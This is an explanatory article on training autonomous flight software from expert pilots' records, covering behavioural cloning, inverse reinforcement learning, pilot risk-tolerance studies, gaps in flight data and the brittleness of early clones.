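# Learning flight decisions from expert pilots: methods, limits and risks

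## What pilots decide in flight and what a machine can record of it

Learning from expert pilots is an approach to autonomous flight in which engineers use records of how experienced pilots fly to train the software that controls an aircraft, or to limit what that software may do. The records may come from simulators, test aircraft or ordinary airline flights. They can include anything from small movements of the stick to the moment a crew abandoned its destination and turned back.

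Researchers try to learn flight decisions from expert pilots because much of good piloting is judgement that nobody has managed to write down as rules. A programmer can put speed limits, checklists and minimum fuel directly into software, but these rules don't settle how an experienced captain applies them when the forecast was wrong and the alternate airport is filling up. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Aviation and Future Outlooks*, Nigam, Choi and colleagues say that anyone can look up the explicit rules for pilots and air traffic controllers, but that the judgement and risk tolerance they bring to unforeseen situations are hard to codify.

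Kochan, Jensen and colleagues (1997), in *A New Approach to Aeronautical Decision-Making*, ran four studies, beginning with unstructured interviews, in search of a general model of the expert pilot that might help novices decide better. Builders of military simulators have gone further and turned experts' knowledge into working programs. Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, describe the usual procedure, which is to interview experts, build a conceptual model of what they know, and code the model as a script such as a decision tree. The work is slow, and knowledge can be lost at each step. Some of it may never come up in the interview. Simpson, in *Naturalistic Decision Making in Aviation Environments*, proposed that experienced pilots use an intuitive strategy to make operational decisions, and a pilot who decides by intuition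 may have no rule to state.

Engineers record pilots' flying and use a computer to look for patterns in it. But a program that copies pilots can act unsafely in situations they never showed it, and a pilot's reason for a choice is often unclear from the choice itself.

### Three levels of pilot behaviour

"How a pilot flies" can mean several things, which happen on very different timescales.

The lowest level consists of control inputs, the moment-by-moment movements of stick, pedals and throttle. At this level, *Human as an Actuator Dynamic Model Identification* (2026) presents a method for finding one mathematical model of a human pilot's responses that holds across several experiments, much as an engineer would model a motor or a valve.

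Control inputs combine into manoeuvres, such as a roll, a climbing turn or a landing. A manoeuvre is fairly easy to check because it has a definite shape. *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes earlier work on level flight, the slow roll and knife-edge flight (flying with the wings vertical), in which researchers generated target values for the aircraft's attitude and motion at each time step and used them to reward a learning program.

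Beyond individual manoeuvres, pilots must judge whether to continue or divert, how much fuel to keep in the tanks and how close they can safely fly to a storm. Regulators deliberately leave some of this to the pilot. For example, the European fuel rules that took effect in October 2022 allow the commander to add discretionary fuel to the planned load, according to ForeFlight, a maker of flight-planning software. Fighter pilots face harder judgements because the aims they must balance can conflict. Gorton and colleagues include among these aims the use of resources, the avoidance of detection and safety in general.

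The levels are nested. The pilot makes a judgement ("go round the storm"), selects a manoeuvre to carry it out (a turn to the left), and performs that manoeuvre through control inputs. Gorton and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for machines, in which a high-level rule determines the subtask and a separate low-level rule for that subtask determines the actions.

Most of the research covers the lower levels. Nigam and colleagues found 17 aviation papers on mimicking experts and seven on predicting how aviation systems behave. Most of these papers dealt with imitating pilots' control of the aircraft, mainly to learn manoeuvres. Even when a learned program makes tactical choices, engineers may not let it decide whether to turn back. In *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026) replaced one branch of a simulated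 fighter's hand-built decision structure with a learned program, but left the branches for avoiding collisions and returning to base running unchanged.

Success in learning manoeuvres is therefore weak evidence that a machine can learn judgements. There is also much less data on judgements. One flight yields thousands of control inputs but usually no decision about diverting.

### A choice between two routes

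An invented example shows what a machine can record of a pilot's judgement. An aircraft has 3,000 kg of fuel, and a threat, such as a storm or a belt of air defences, lies between it and its destination. The pilot can fly direct or take a detour.

| Route | Fuel burnt | Fuel left on arrival | Chance of losing the aircraft to the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1,000 kg | 2,000 kg | 2.0% |
| Detour | 1,400 kg | 1,600 kg | 0.5% |

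The expert takes the detour.

Survivability, the chance that the aircraft is not lost to the threat, is 98.0% on the direct route and 99.5% on the detour. The case uses risks of loss far higher than any airline would accept, to keep the arithmetic readable. It also leaves out all other risks on either route.

### States, actions and rewards

To learn from a choice like this, a computer needs it in a standard form, as a state and an action. The state is what has been recorded about the aircraft and its surroundings at one moment. Here, that means the aircraft's position, its 3,000 kg of fuel and the location of the threat. The action is what the pilot does in that state. It can be described as a judgement, "direct" or "detour", or as a control input, such as moving the stick two degrees.

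A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns a state into an action. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) writes it as π(*a* | *s*), the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*. A pilot who takes a detour nine times in ten in a given state also has a policy in this sense. A demonstration is a recorded flight or decision by a pilot, used as training data. In practice, it is a sequence of pairs, each made up of a state and the action the pilot took in it.

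The experiment by Dantas and colleagues shows how small such a data set can be. A Brazilian Air Force pilot flew one climb-and-dive manoeuvre 30 times in an F-16 simulator, always from the same starting point. The researchers trimmed each recording to 39 frames, for a total of 1,170. The action was the pilot's pitch, roll and throttle input. They tried two versions of the state. The short version held seven quantities read directly from instruments: altitude, the pitch, roll and yaw angles, the radial angle, the distance to a point on the ground and the difference in altitude. The full version added nine derived velocities, rotation rates and accelerations.

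With the full state, a simple neural network accounted for about 73% of the variation in the pilot's inputs; with the short state, it accounted for 32%. A network that also used the last few time steps accounted for 97% and 67%, because a program can work out some of the missing speeds from how the readings change. The flights were the same in every case, but a state that leaves out something the pilot was responding to makes the pilot's inputs look more erratic than they were.

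The remaining term is the reward function, a formula that scores states and actions so that a good policy earns a high total score. For the two routes, a simple reward function might subtract one point for each kilogram of fuel burnt and a large number of points for a lost aircraft. Which route scores better depends on how large that second number is. It is a trade-off weight, a number that sets how much of one thing, such as fuel, is worth giving up for another, such as a lower chance of loss. Pilots' recordings do not contain this weight. As *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains, a data set of demonstrations typically holds states and actions but no rewards.

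Three families of methods put these pieces together in different ways:

- Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function that engineers have written and finds a policy by trial and error, usually in a simulator.
- Imitation learning starts from demonstrations and trains a policy to act as the pilot did. In its simplest form it needs no reward function.
- Inverse reinforcement learning also starts from demonstrations, but infers a reward function that would explain them. Engineers can then train a policy on that reward function.

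Some sources, including general textbooks, count inverse reinforcement learning as a kind of imitation learning. Nigam and colleagues separate the two by their output, which is a policy for imitation learning and a reward function for inverse reinforcement learning. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) classes both as imitation learning but describes the same difference in output, and the output is what matters to someone deciding whether to trust the result.

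Which family of methods suits a task depends partly on the task's level. Dantas and colleagues argue that learning from reward works when someone can write down the objective, and that many manoeuvres lack one because they are defined by how an expert flies them. Judgements fall in between. Any pilot can name the ingredients, fuel and danger, and a programmer can put both into a formula, but the pilot usually cannot say how much weight to give each.

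### What a recording leaves out

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004) reported that the recorders airlines use for routine analysis sometimes supported more than 2,000 parameters, and that systems normally sampled most parameters once a second. Nearly all of this data describes the aircraft. *Breaking the Silos* (2024), from the European Operators Flight Data Monitoring forum, a voluntary safety group, warns that flight data alone shows at best what happened, not why.

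The forum gives the example of two long landings. At Dubai, an aircraft touched down so far along the runway that the monitoring software raised its most serious alert, red. At New Delhi, another touched down 1,033 m past the runway threshold and triggered an amber alert, the middle grade. The Dubai runway was dry and 4,315 m long, the aircraft had a headwind, and 3,255 m remained. The New Delhi aircraft was close to its maximum landing weight and slightly fast, with an 11-knot tailwind. The performance calculation for its planned brake setting left a margin of 215 m, which the long touchdown used up, so the crew had to brake manually. The alerts alone would rank Dubai first, and an analyst needs the weather and performance data to see that New Delhi was the more serious event. EOFDM adds that further analysis would require the crew's own account.

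For a program that learns from pilots, the omissions fall under five heads:

- What the pilot saw. Lightning on one side, or a gap in the cloud on the other, can settle a choice of route. Analysts can add weather reports afterwards, but a report from a ground station is a poor substitute for the view from the cockpit.
- What the pilot believed. A pilot who thinks the storm is moving away acts on that belief whether or not it is true. EOFDM lists the crew's perception, intentions and rationale among the things that a written safety report can add to flight data.
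- What the pilot heard by radio. A detour may simply be a controller's instruction. This gap is partly a matter of effort, since sound recordings exist. Nigam and colleagues list one public data set, TartanAviation, that combines 3,374 hours of air traffic control speech with 661 days of aircraft tracks.
- What the pilot feared. It might be the storm, or landing with little fuel, or an interview with the chief pilot. No flight instrument measures it, and the three fears can pull towards different routes.
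- What someone had ordered the pilot to do. A company's fuel policy or a commander's instruction to arrive by a certain time may exist on paper, but the flight data will show only a pilot who seems to like saving fuel or flying fast.

A recording also leaves out the option the pilot rejected. A recording of the expert's flight would show a turn and a fuel burn of 1,400 kg. It would not include the figures of 2.0% and 0.5% or show whether the pilot considered the direct route.

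Airlines can recover some of what flight recorders miss. The FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006) contrasts the "airplane perspective" of recorder data with voluntary reports, which give the crew's view of why something happened, and with trained observers, who ride in the cockpit and note weather, clearances and time pressure. However, the FAA warns that pilots who suspect spying may put on an "angel" performance, and a machine trained on it would learn how pilots fly when someone is watching. Airline programmes also hide the crew's identity early in processing. Under the arrangement the FAA describes, follow-up questions normally go through a "gatekeeper", typically a line captain chosen by the pilots' association, so engineers who train a policy on the anonymous data cannot question the crew themselves.

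Cockpit cameras would add a little to the record. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, has long called for image recorders on airliners, which must carry only data and voice recorders. In March 2026 the Transportation Safety Board of Canada closed a 23-year-old file on the subject. *TSB Recommendation A03-08* (2026) notes that no major civil aviation authority had made image recorders compulsory for transport aeroplanes, and cites privacy, data protection, security and cost among the obstacles. The board still expects images to give investigators objective information on what crews do and on conditions in the cockpit. Images would fill in some of the actions and a little more of the state, but the pilot's estimate of the danger on each route would still have to be guessed.

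## How experienced pilots weigh risk and fuel, and how consistent they are

Much of the evidence on how pilots weigh danger comes from paper exercises, because a researcher who invents a flight knows what information the pilot had. Many pilots face the same problem, and the researcher varies the weather, the odds or the price of fuel. The answers show only what pilots say they would do. Airline fuel records cover real flights, but the researcher has far less control over the conditions.

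### Finding the weights in a pilot's ratings

The usual technique is policy capturing. A pilot rates a set of scenarios that differ in a few cues, such as visibility and cloud height. A regression then fits a formula to the ratings, finding the weight for each cue that best reproduces them. This works even if the pilot cannot say what the weights are.

Driskill, Weissmuller and colleagues (1997), in *The Use of Weather Information in Aeronautical Decision-Making*, mailed such an exercise to 1,200 American pilots and received 326 replies. The respondents averaged 52 years of age and 3,845 flying hours. They imagined flying by sight for about an hour in a single-engine aircraft with a broken navigation radio. The exercise covered three routes (over water, mountains and flatter land), each with 27 combinations of weather. The pilots rated how comfortable they would feel in each case, from 0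 to 100.

The weather had to become numbers before a regression could use it. For this the researchers took ratings from 22 experienced pilots, who had scored how safe each level of ceiling (the height of the cloud base), visibility and precipitation would be for a novice. They then fitted a formula of this form to each pilot's 27 ratings on each route:

comfort = *b*₀ + *b*₁*C* + *b*₂*V* + *b*₃*P* + *b*₄*CV* + *b*₅*CP* + *b*₆*VP* + *b*₇*CVP*

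Here *C*, *V* and *P* are the experts' scores for ceiling, visibility and precipitation, and the *b*s are the pilot's own weights. The product terms allow low cloud to matter more when visibility is also poor.

On average, the formula accounted for 66% of the variation in a pilot's ratings over water, 73% over flatter land and 77% over mountains. These figures slightly overstate how well the formula fits, because a formula with seven terms fitted to 27 random numbers would account for about a quarter of their variation by chance. The individual weights are also easy to misread, because a factor such as ceiling enters the formula both alone and in products with other factors, and only its total effect is meaningful. Over flatter land, for example, the average weight on ceiling alone was −0.41, although pilots did not prefer low cloud.

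The average ratings themselves are easier to interpret. These four come from the route over water:

| Ceiling | Visibility (nautical miles) | Precipitation | Mean comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 ft | more than 8 | none | 90.9 |
| 4,000 ft | 7 | moderate rain | 72.9 |
| 1,600 ft | 8 | none | 72.2 |
| 5,000 ft | 8 | freezing rain | 5.0 |

Pilots were about as comfortable under low cloud in dry air as under high cloud in moderate rain, so one good condition could make up for a poor one. Psychologists call this a compensatory strategy. The exception was freezing rain, which can coat a small aircraft in ice and made pilots deeply uncomfortable even with high cloud and good visibility.

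Driskill and colleagues compared several simple rules with the average ratings. Rules that added or multiplied the three scores matched the ratings best. A rule that used only the worst of the three scores, with a cut-off, also did fairly well, which the researchers took as a sign that individual pilots have personal minimums below which they become reluctant to fly.

However, averaging across pilots can hide their personal minimums. Suppose one pilot refuses to fly when the cloud base is below 1,000 ft, another below 1,500 ft and a third below 2,000 ft. Their average willingness to fly falls gradually as the cloud base drops, which looks like a smooth trade-off even though each pilot applies a fixed limit. Pilots may well rely on fixed limits more than the comparison suggests.

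Hunter, Martinussen and Wiggins (2003), in *Understanding how pilots make weather-related decisions*, reported results on the same kind of task from 326 American, 104 Norwegian and 51 Australian pilots. Compensatory rules fitted better in all three countries, and the countries' average scenario ratings were very highly correlated.

### Where pilots disagree

Pilots agree much more on which weather is worse than on how much bad weather they would accept. When Driskill and colleagues grouped pilots by how they weighed the weather, the pilots fell into four groups on each route. Over water, the most cautious group (24 pilots) gave an average comfort rating of 13.8, and the boldest (84 pilots) gave 55.3. The lowest ceiling pilots would accept for a daytime visual flight averaged 2,775 ft in the most cautious group and 1,882 ft in the boldest.

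Age, certificates, flying experience and the other background items together accounted for about 16% of the variation in comfort, so they are little help in telling these pilots apart. The bolder groups tended to have more experience of the terrain in question, but that experience could have made them more capable or merely more relaxed. A comfort rating reflects both the danger of the weather and the pilot's confidence in handling it. This matters if a machine is to learn from the rating, because the machine may fly better or worse than the pilot who gave it.

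A pilot's caution can also vary by route. In an earlier study of 150 pilots in South Texas, the same research team found that some belonged to a conservative group on one route and a bolder group on another.

The Texans also gave much lower ratings overall, which may be partly due to the wording of the exercise. The researchers told them they need not give their most comfortable scenario a 100. The mailed version left out this instruction, and the pilots who answered it tended to use the whole scale, from 0 to 100. A difference in ratings caused by wording could easily be mistaken for a difference in courage.

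### Putting a price on safety

A pilot gives nothing up by feeling uncomfortable about a storm, but flying around it takes extra fuel and time. Knecht and Frazier (2015), in *Pilots' Risk Perception and Risk Tolerance Using Graphical Risk-Proxy Gradients*, asked 30 pilots to weigh the risk against the fuel and time on paper. Each pilot drew a line from departure to destination on a map with three patches of dangerous weather in the way. Most were flight instructors, with a median age of 24 and a median of 475 flying hours.

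The pilots drew routes on three maps that marked danger in colours from light green to dark red. A scale beside each map gave the probability of significant damage to the aircraft for each colour. The maps had identical shapes and colours but different scales, so dark red meant a 1 in 8 chance of damage on the riskiest map, 1 in 40 on the middle one and 1 in 200 on the safest. On each map the pilots drew one route for a day with normal fuel prices and no hurry, and another for a day when fuel cost twice as much and they were late for an important engagement.

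The researchers took the riskiest area that each route crossed as a measure of the risk the pilot would accept. The averages, turned into rough odds, were:

| Map | Normal fuel price, no hurry | Double fuel price, late |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest | 1 in 900 | 1 in 300 |
| Middle | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 900 |
| Safest | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 1,500 |

Expensive fuel and lateness doubled or tripled the risk pilots accepted. This is not irrational in itself. A shorter route is worth more when fuel is expensive, so even a pilot with perfectly stable priorities would cut the corner more closely. But an engineer could not tell from the recorded route alone that the pilot was late.

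The differences between the maps are harder to interpret. Knecht and Frazier argue that a pilot who understood the odds should accept the same maximum risk on every map. That standard is right for a pilot with a fixed limit, but one who trades danger against distance would take a longer detour on the riskier map, as these pilots did, and might still face more danger because there was more to avoid.

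Even so, the researchers suspected that some pilots had looked at the colours and paid little attention to the numbers. The share of pilots who accepted a 1 in 800 chance of damage or worse rose from 6.7% on the safest map, when they were not in a hurry, to 75.9% on the riskiest map, when they were late. If many followed a rule such as "green is safe and red is dangerous", their routes are weak evidence of the probability of damage they would knowingly accept.

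Individual pilots were somewhat consistent from map to map. Across the riskiest and middle maps, those who took more risk on one drawing tended to take more on the others, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.84 (1 would mean that the pilots always ranked in the same order). An engineer might therefore learn from such a sample which pilots are bolder than others, but would be less likely to find a single number for each pilot's risk tolerance. The exercise was also less demanding than a real flight, because the researchers promised that the weather would not move and pilots risked nothing by drawing a bold route.

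### Fuel decisions under the airline's eye

Airline captains make fuel decisions every working day, and their employers would like them to burn less. *The Impact of Management Practices on Employee Productivity* (Gosnell, List and Metcalfe, 2020) reports a field experiment with 335 captains at Virgin Atlantic. The airline tracked whether they adjusted the final fuel load accurately, whether they used less fuel in the air than planned, and whether they taxied in after landing with an engine shut down.

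The experiment tested monitoring, feedback on performance, personal targets, and a "prosocial" incentive, which was a donation to charity when a captain met the targets. Gosnell and colleagues found that these practices significantly improved the captains' fuel-saving behaviour, and that monitoring and targets accounted for most of the improvement. The captains' job satisfaction also rose.

The effect of monitoring fits the FAA's warning that pilots may fly differently when someone is watching. A machine trained on recordings from before and after the experiment began would learn two different ways of flying from the same experts. The three tracked behaviours are mostly matters of care and technique, so although the experiment shows that captains' use of fuel responds to management, it gives little reason to think that they accepted more danger to please the airline.

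*Part 121 flight crew discouraged from uploading additional discretionary fuel*, published by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau in June 2025, describes confidential complaints from captains at an unnamed airline about discretionary fuel, the extra fuel that captains add to the planned load for safety. The airline had begun sending each captain a graph comparing their additions with everyone else's, and had asked those who added the most to explain why. According to the airline, this group made up about 1% of captains and consistently added between 180% and 260% more per flight than their peers.

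The captains feared that someone might take less fuel than they judged necessary in order to look better on the graph. The airline replied that the messages were educational and that it had never threatened punishment. Australia's aviation regulator accepted that the fuel policy met the rules and did not agree that such feedback would lead captains to breach their duties. None of this shows that any captain took off with too little fuel.

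It does show how hard it is to tell whether a pilot is cautious or just flies in circumstances that call for more fuel. One of the captains pointed out that pilots who usually work late shifts often arrive close to an airport's night curfew, so they have good reason to carry fuel for a diversion, unlike colleagues on early shifts. A late-shift captain would therefore look unusually cautious on the graph, and a program that learned from fuel loads without the shift pattern would also mistake the extra fuel for caution.

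CHIRP, a British scheme for confidential safety reports, has published a similar complaint. The person who filed it objected to judging fuel by whether the crew burnt it, since unburnt fuel may still have been a sensible precaution. In the United States, a recorded fuel load may not be the captain's judgement alone. Dinler, Kumar and colleagues interviewed seven pilots at low-cost airlines there, who said that captains share responsibility with dispatchers, the ground staff who plan and follow flights.

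### Pressing on

Pilots sometimes continue with a plan after the conditions that justified it no longer exist. Psychologists call this plan continuation, and a machine trained on everything pilots do would learn it too.

One suspected cause is the effort a pilot has already put in. According to *Effects of distance flown on pilot decision making in continued flight* (2024), earlier research found that bad-weather accidents happen further into the planned flight than other accidents do. Perhaps pilots who have come a long way are reluctant to waste the journey. Another possible explanation is that pilots check the weather before they leave and tend to stay if they can see a storm at the departure airport, so the bad weather they do meet is more often some way off. Accident records can't easily separate the two explanations, which is a good reason to run experiments.

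Another suspected cause is the way a pilot frames the choice. Prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, holds that people tend to avoid risks when they think about gains and take them when they think about losses. A captain may see a diversion as a sure way to get everyone on the ground, or as the certain loss of a planned arrival that might still be possible by carrying on. In 1995 the psychologists O'Hare and Smitheram tested the idea with pilots on a simulated flight into worsening weather. Pilots who considered the decision in terms of gains were less likely to continue than those who considered it in terms of losses. Both groups faced the same weather, and a flight recorder would not have captured the difference in framing.

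Pilots seem more inclined to stick to their plan near the end of a flight. In a post for Cambridge University Press, a researcher describes "cognitive lockup", the tendency to stay with a task instead of switching to a more urgent one. It often appears on final approach, when workload is high and the runway is close, and the researcher attributes it to ordinary human psychology, not recklessness. Pilots on final approach should climb away and try again if their speed or position is outside the limits. Enough of them continue anyway that the Flight Safety Foundation, an industry safety body, has reported on a large study of why.

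Pilots may also give too little weight to warning signs. *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, described an experiment in which participants decided in five scenarios whether to head for a nearby airstrip or re-route. Each scenario included two reassuring facts, such as another pilot having flown the route minutes earlier, and one worrying fact, such as very low visibility. Participants showed no real preference for either kind when asked which fact was most important. The article describes this as a failure to look for evidence against landing. That seems slightly harsh, because a recent report from another pilot is also good evidence, but a single serious hazard should be able to outweigh any number of reassurances.

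Other pressures come from the people around the pilot. *Situational pressures on aviation decision making* draws on interviews with 28 pilots in Alaska, who described challenging flights and the social and psychological pressures on their decisions. Interviews like these suggest what a data set would need to record, though they can't establish how often such pressure changes a decision.

Most flights that continue despite the risks end safely, so an engineer who filters recordings by whether the flight landed safely will keep many bad decisions.

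### The case for trusting experts

Some psychologists would object that all this makes pilots look worse than they are. Their best-known argument is the recognition-primed decision model, which the psychologist Gary Klein developed in the 1980s from studies of experienced fire commanders. In Klein's account, experts under time pressure recognise the situation as a familiar type, which brings a workable action to mind, so they rarely list and compare options. They then imagine carrying out the action. If they foresee no problem, they act. Otherwise, they adjust the plan or try the next one that occurs to them.

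On this view, a pilot who turns away from a storm may never have weighed fuel against danger. A regression can still reproduce the pilot's ratings without describing how the pilot reached them. The flight recording shows only the route flown, and the pilot may never have considered another. Recognition works more like a policy than a reward function, since the pilot never scores the alternatives.

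If Klein is right, expertise lies largely in noticing the right things. In *The relationship between pre-flight decision-making and cue utilization*, Wiggins, Azar and Loveday (2012) gave 51 licensed pilots an online test of how well they picked out and used cues. The pilots' results were related to their decisions in a pre-flight scenario. Such a test might identify expert judgement better than a count of flying hours. But a link between cue use and a pilot's choice doesn't establish that the choice was the safer one.

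Experts also need practice with clear results to develop good intuition. Pilots get this from landings, because they make thousands and feel at once when one goes badly. Most decisions about risk don't give such clear feedback. A pilot who flew the invented direct route twenty times, at a 2% risk each time, would have about a two-in-three chance of never coming to harm, and might reasonably conclude that the route was fine. Real risks in airline flying are far smaller, so pilots learn about them even more slowly from experience. The case for copying experts is therefore stronger for manoeuvres than for judgements about how much danger to accept.

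### Choosing whom to copy

Experienced pilots differ widely in the risks they will take, and their experience doesn't explain much of the difference, so experience alone is not enough to define an expert. Accidents are also too rare to use for ranking individual captains by judgement. Copying one pilot at a time would at least give the machine a single set of habits to learn, but it would make that pilot's peculiarities the standard.

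A different problem with averaging many pilots is that the average may not describe any of them. In the example of the three pilots with different cloud limits, the average pilot is moderately willing to fly with cloud at 1,200 ft, while each real pilot would either fly or stay at home.

Pilots largely agree about which conditions are worse than others. The ordinary pilots whom Driskill and colleagues surveyed largely shared the experts' view of the weather, and the pattern held across three countries. A machine can sensibly learn this ranking from pilots. Learning when to turn back is less straightforward, because pilots differ on how much danger they will accept, and their limits change when they are late or fuel is expensive. An airline or regulator that lets the training data set the machine's limit is choosing one without knowing what it is.

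The level would also have to suit the job. All of these studies concern civil flying, where the worst result of caution is usually a late arrival. A military crew may have to weigh its own survival against the purpose of the mission, and weights drawn from decisions about weather don't show how much the mission is worth.

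## Copying a pilot's actions from recorded flights

Behavioural cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. Engineers train a program to predict the pilot's action from the recorded state, then use its predictions to operate the controls. They often call the resulting policy a clone.

### Turning a recording into a policy

Engineers first have to match each action with the state that prompted it. A pilot who sees a wing drop takes time to move the stick, and by then the aircraft is in a different state. In *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, Bain and Sammut (2001) put the response time to a sudden event in flight at a second or more, with a lot of variation. Pilots may also prepare a response before an event happens, so a recording can't show exactly what they were responding to. Bain and Sammut settled for a fixed delay. Their simulator stored each control movement with the state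 from a set time earlier, and the finished autopilot waited about that long before acting.

The engineers must also choose the inputs, which should include whatever the pilot was responding to. Camacho and Brazdil (2001), in *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones*, made this easier by using a simulator that did not draw the landscape, so the pilot had to fly on instruments that the program could also read. This works well for a simulated turn, but it would not help a program learn how pilots judge a storm by eye.

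Training consists of adjusting the program until its predictions come close to the pilot's actions. For a neural network *f* with adjustable numbers θ, engineers commonly minimise the mean squared error over the *N* recorded pairs:

*L*(θ) = (1/*N*) Σ ‖*f*(*s*ᵢ; θ) − *a*ᵢ‖²

Here *s*ᵢ is a recorded state, *a*ᵢ is what the pilot did in it, and *f*(*s*ᵢ; θ) is the program's prediction. If the pilot moved the stick 2 degrees and the program predicted 5, that pair adds 9 to the sum. The aim of training is to make this sum as small as possible, and a formula used this way is called a loss.

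Squared error has an awkward side effect when pilots solve the same problem in different ways. Suppose a storm lies straight ahead, and the recorded pilots turned 30 degrees left half the time and 30 degrees right the other half. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average, which is zero, and it takes the aircraft into the storm. Engineers can avoid this by training a policy that gives probabilities, π(*a* | *s*), and minimising a different loss:

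*L*(θ) = −(1/*N*) Σ log π(*a*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ)

This loss falls as the policy gives a higher probability to what the pilot did, so the policy can learn to turn left half the time and right half the time, and never fly straight ahead. Some newer robot policies get a similar result by starting from random numbers and converting them, in a few steps, into one plausible action.

Both losses weight every recorded moment equally, so an error of one degree counts the same at cruising altitude as just above the runway. They also include only states from the pilot's own flying. Once the clone has control, its small errors can carry the aircraft into states that are not in the recordings, where its next errors may be larger.

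### *Learning to Fly*

In *Learning to Fly* (1992), Sammut, Hurst and colleagues modified a flight simulator to log each user's actions. Three people each flew the same flight plan 30 times, using a mouse as the stick and keys for thrust and flaps. Each flight involved up to 1,000 control actions, giving about 90,000 recorded events in total. Each event contained the aircraft's position, speed, orientation and fuel, along with the control settings.

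The flight plan had seven stages. The pilot took off and climbed to 2,000 feet, levelled out and flew away from the airfield, turned right, turned left to head back, lined up with the runway, descended and landed. The researchers split every recording into these stages and trained a separate decision tree for each of four controls in each stage. A decision tree is a series of questions about the state that ends in an action. Each person's autopilot had 28 trees, and hand-written code determined which stage the flight had reached.

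Each autopilot was trained on one person's flights because people fly the same plan differently. For instance, one pilot may hold altitude with the throttle and another with the elevator, the surface that pitches the nose up or down. A program trained on both pilots' flights would have to reconcile two sets of habits that each work on their own.

This is the rule for the elevator during take-off, learned from one person's flights:

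```
nose angle above 4 degrees:      keep the stick level
nose angle 4 degrees or less:
    airspeed zero:               keep the stick level
    airspeed above zero:         pitch up strongly
```

The rule pulls the nose up once the aircraft is moving and stops pulling when the nose reaches 4 degrees. Because of the built-in delay, the nose usually keeps rising to about 11 degrees, which is close to what the pilot achieved. A reader of the rule who didn't know about the delay would conclude that the pilot was aiming for 4 degrees.

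Trees can also work together without referring to each other. In a simplified version of the left turn, one tree banks the aircraft, and the elevator tree pulls the nose up whenever the aircraft is banked. Together they produce a coordinated turn.

The researchers pruned each tree little by little until the autopilot could no longer control the aircraft, then kept the smallest tree that still worked.

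### Smoother than the pilot, but brittle

The clones flew more smoothly than the pilots they had learned from, which Bain and Sammut call the "clean-up effect". When a pilot's attention wanders, the aircraft drifts and the pilot corrects it. These slips and corrections differ from flight to flight, so pruning the decision tree tends to remove them and leave the regular pattern.

Camacho and Brazdil measured the effect in a simulated F-16. One of them flew 90 level left turns, each with a randomly chosen target altitude, bank angle and final heading. They then trained clones on half of the turns with two tree-building programs, C4.5 and CART. The table gives the average distance from the target values in the other half.

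| Pilot | Altitude (ft) | Climb rate (ft/min) | Bank angle (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 21 | 194 | 0.71 |
| C4.5 clone | 34 | 94 | 0.5 |
| CART clone | 14 | 104 | 0.4 |

The CART clone was steadier than the human on all three measures, and the C4.5 clone was steadier on two. Earlier clones had learned where to put the control in each situation. Both of these clones benefited from learning instead whether to move it and by how much, then waiting to see the effect.

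Clean-up removes only inconsistent mistakes. If a pilot makes the same mistake on every flight, the clone will learn it. Training may also discard valuable behavior because it is rare. If a pilot breaks off one landing in thirty for a good reason, the recordings will contain only a few examples, and a program that simplifies its rules could easily treat them as noise.

The early clones were also brittle. Bain and Sammut say that a clone can fail entirely in a situation its training data doesn't cover. They attribute this to the rules, which link situations to actions without including what the actions are meant to achieve. A clone that has learned "at this height and distance, pull back" can't work out another way to reach the runway if a gust pushes it off course.

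The rules were also hard to check by reading them, since the trees for the landing alone came to 8,542 lines of computer code. Bain and Sammut tried to address both problems by learning two sets of rules. One determined goals, such as the nose angle at a given height, and the other predicted which control movement would achieve them. The new landing rules took up 680 lines and were learned from five flights instead of 30. The new program made a reasonable approach to the runway but did not yet land as well as the older clone.

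In 1994, Rui Camacho and Donald Michie, who was on the 1992 team, used behavioural cloning to fly a simulated F-16. Camacho and Brazdil later wrote that both the 1992 and 1994 experiments showed a lack of robustness.

### Thirty flights from one starting point

The Brazilian experiment with the climb-and-dive manoeuvre used modern neural networks and far less data. Dantas and colleagues trained on 21 of the pilot's 30 recordings and tested on the other nine. They compared three networks. The simplest, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), received the state at a single moment. The other two, an LSTM and a GRU, received the last five time steps. Both are recurrent networks, which carry information forward from one step to the next.

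The researchers scored the networks with *R*², the share of the variation in the pilot's commands that the predictions account for:

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average command)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and a program that always predicts the average command scores 0. Cutting the 16 inputs to the seven instrument readings worsened the MLP's predictions more than those of the recurrent networks.

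The researchers had only thirty flights, so they tried adding synthetic ones. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each flight into a few numbers and can generate new flights from similar numbers. They smoothed the generated flights and asked experts to review them.

| Network | Inputs | *R*² with no synthetic flights | *R*² with 150 synthetic flights |
|---|---|---|---|
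| MLP | all 16 | 0.726 | 0.397 |
| LSTM | all 16 | 0.970 | 0.939 |
| GRU | all 16 | 0.971 | 0.937 |
| MLP | 7 readings | 0.323 | 0.439 |
| LSTM | 7 readings | 0.672 | 0.681 |
| GRU | 7 readings | 0.670 | 0.681 |

Adding synthetic flights made every fully informed network score worse, and adding more made the scores worse still. Dantas and colleagues explain that these networks already had any information the extra flights could supply, so the flights mainly trained them on flying that differed slightly from the pilot's. The MLP with seven readings did improve, reaching 0.455 with 60 synthetic flights. But a generator trained on one pilot's recordings has no other information about that pilot, and it can't show what the pilot would do from a different starting point.

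Because the recordings were so alike, a program that played back the average command for each frame might also have scored well, but Dantas and colleagues don't compare their networks with one. The nine test flights show that the networks could predict the pilot's commands on another flight of the same kind, but not how they would respond if the aircraft started 500 feet lower.

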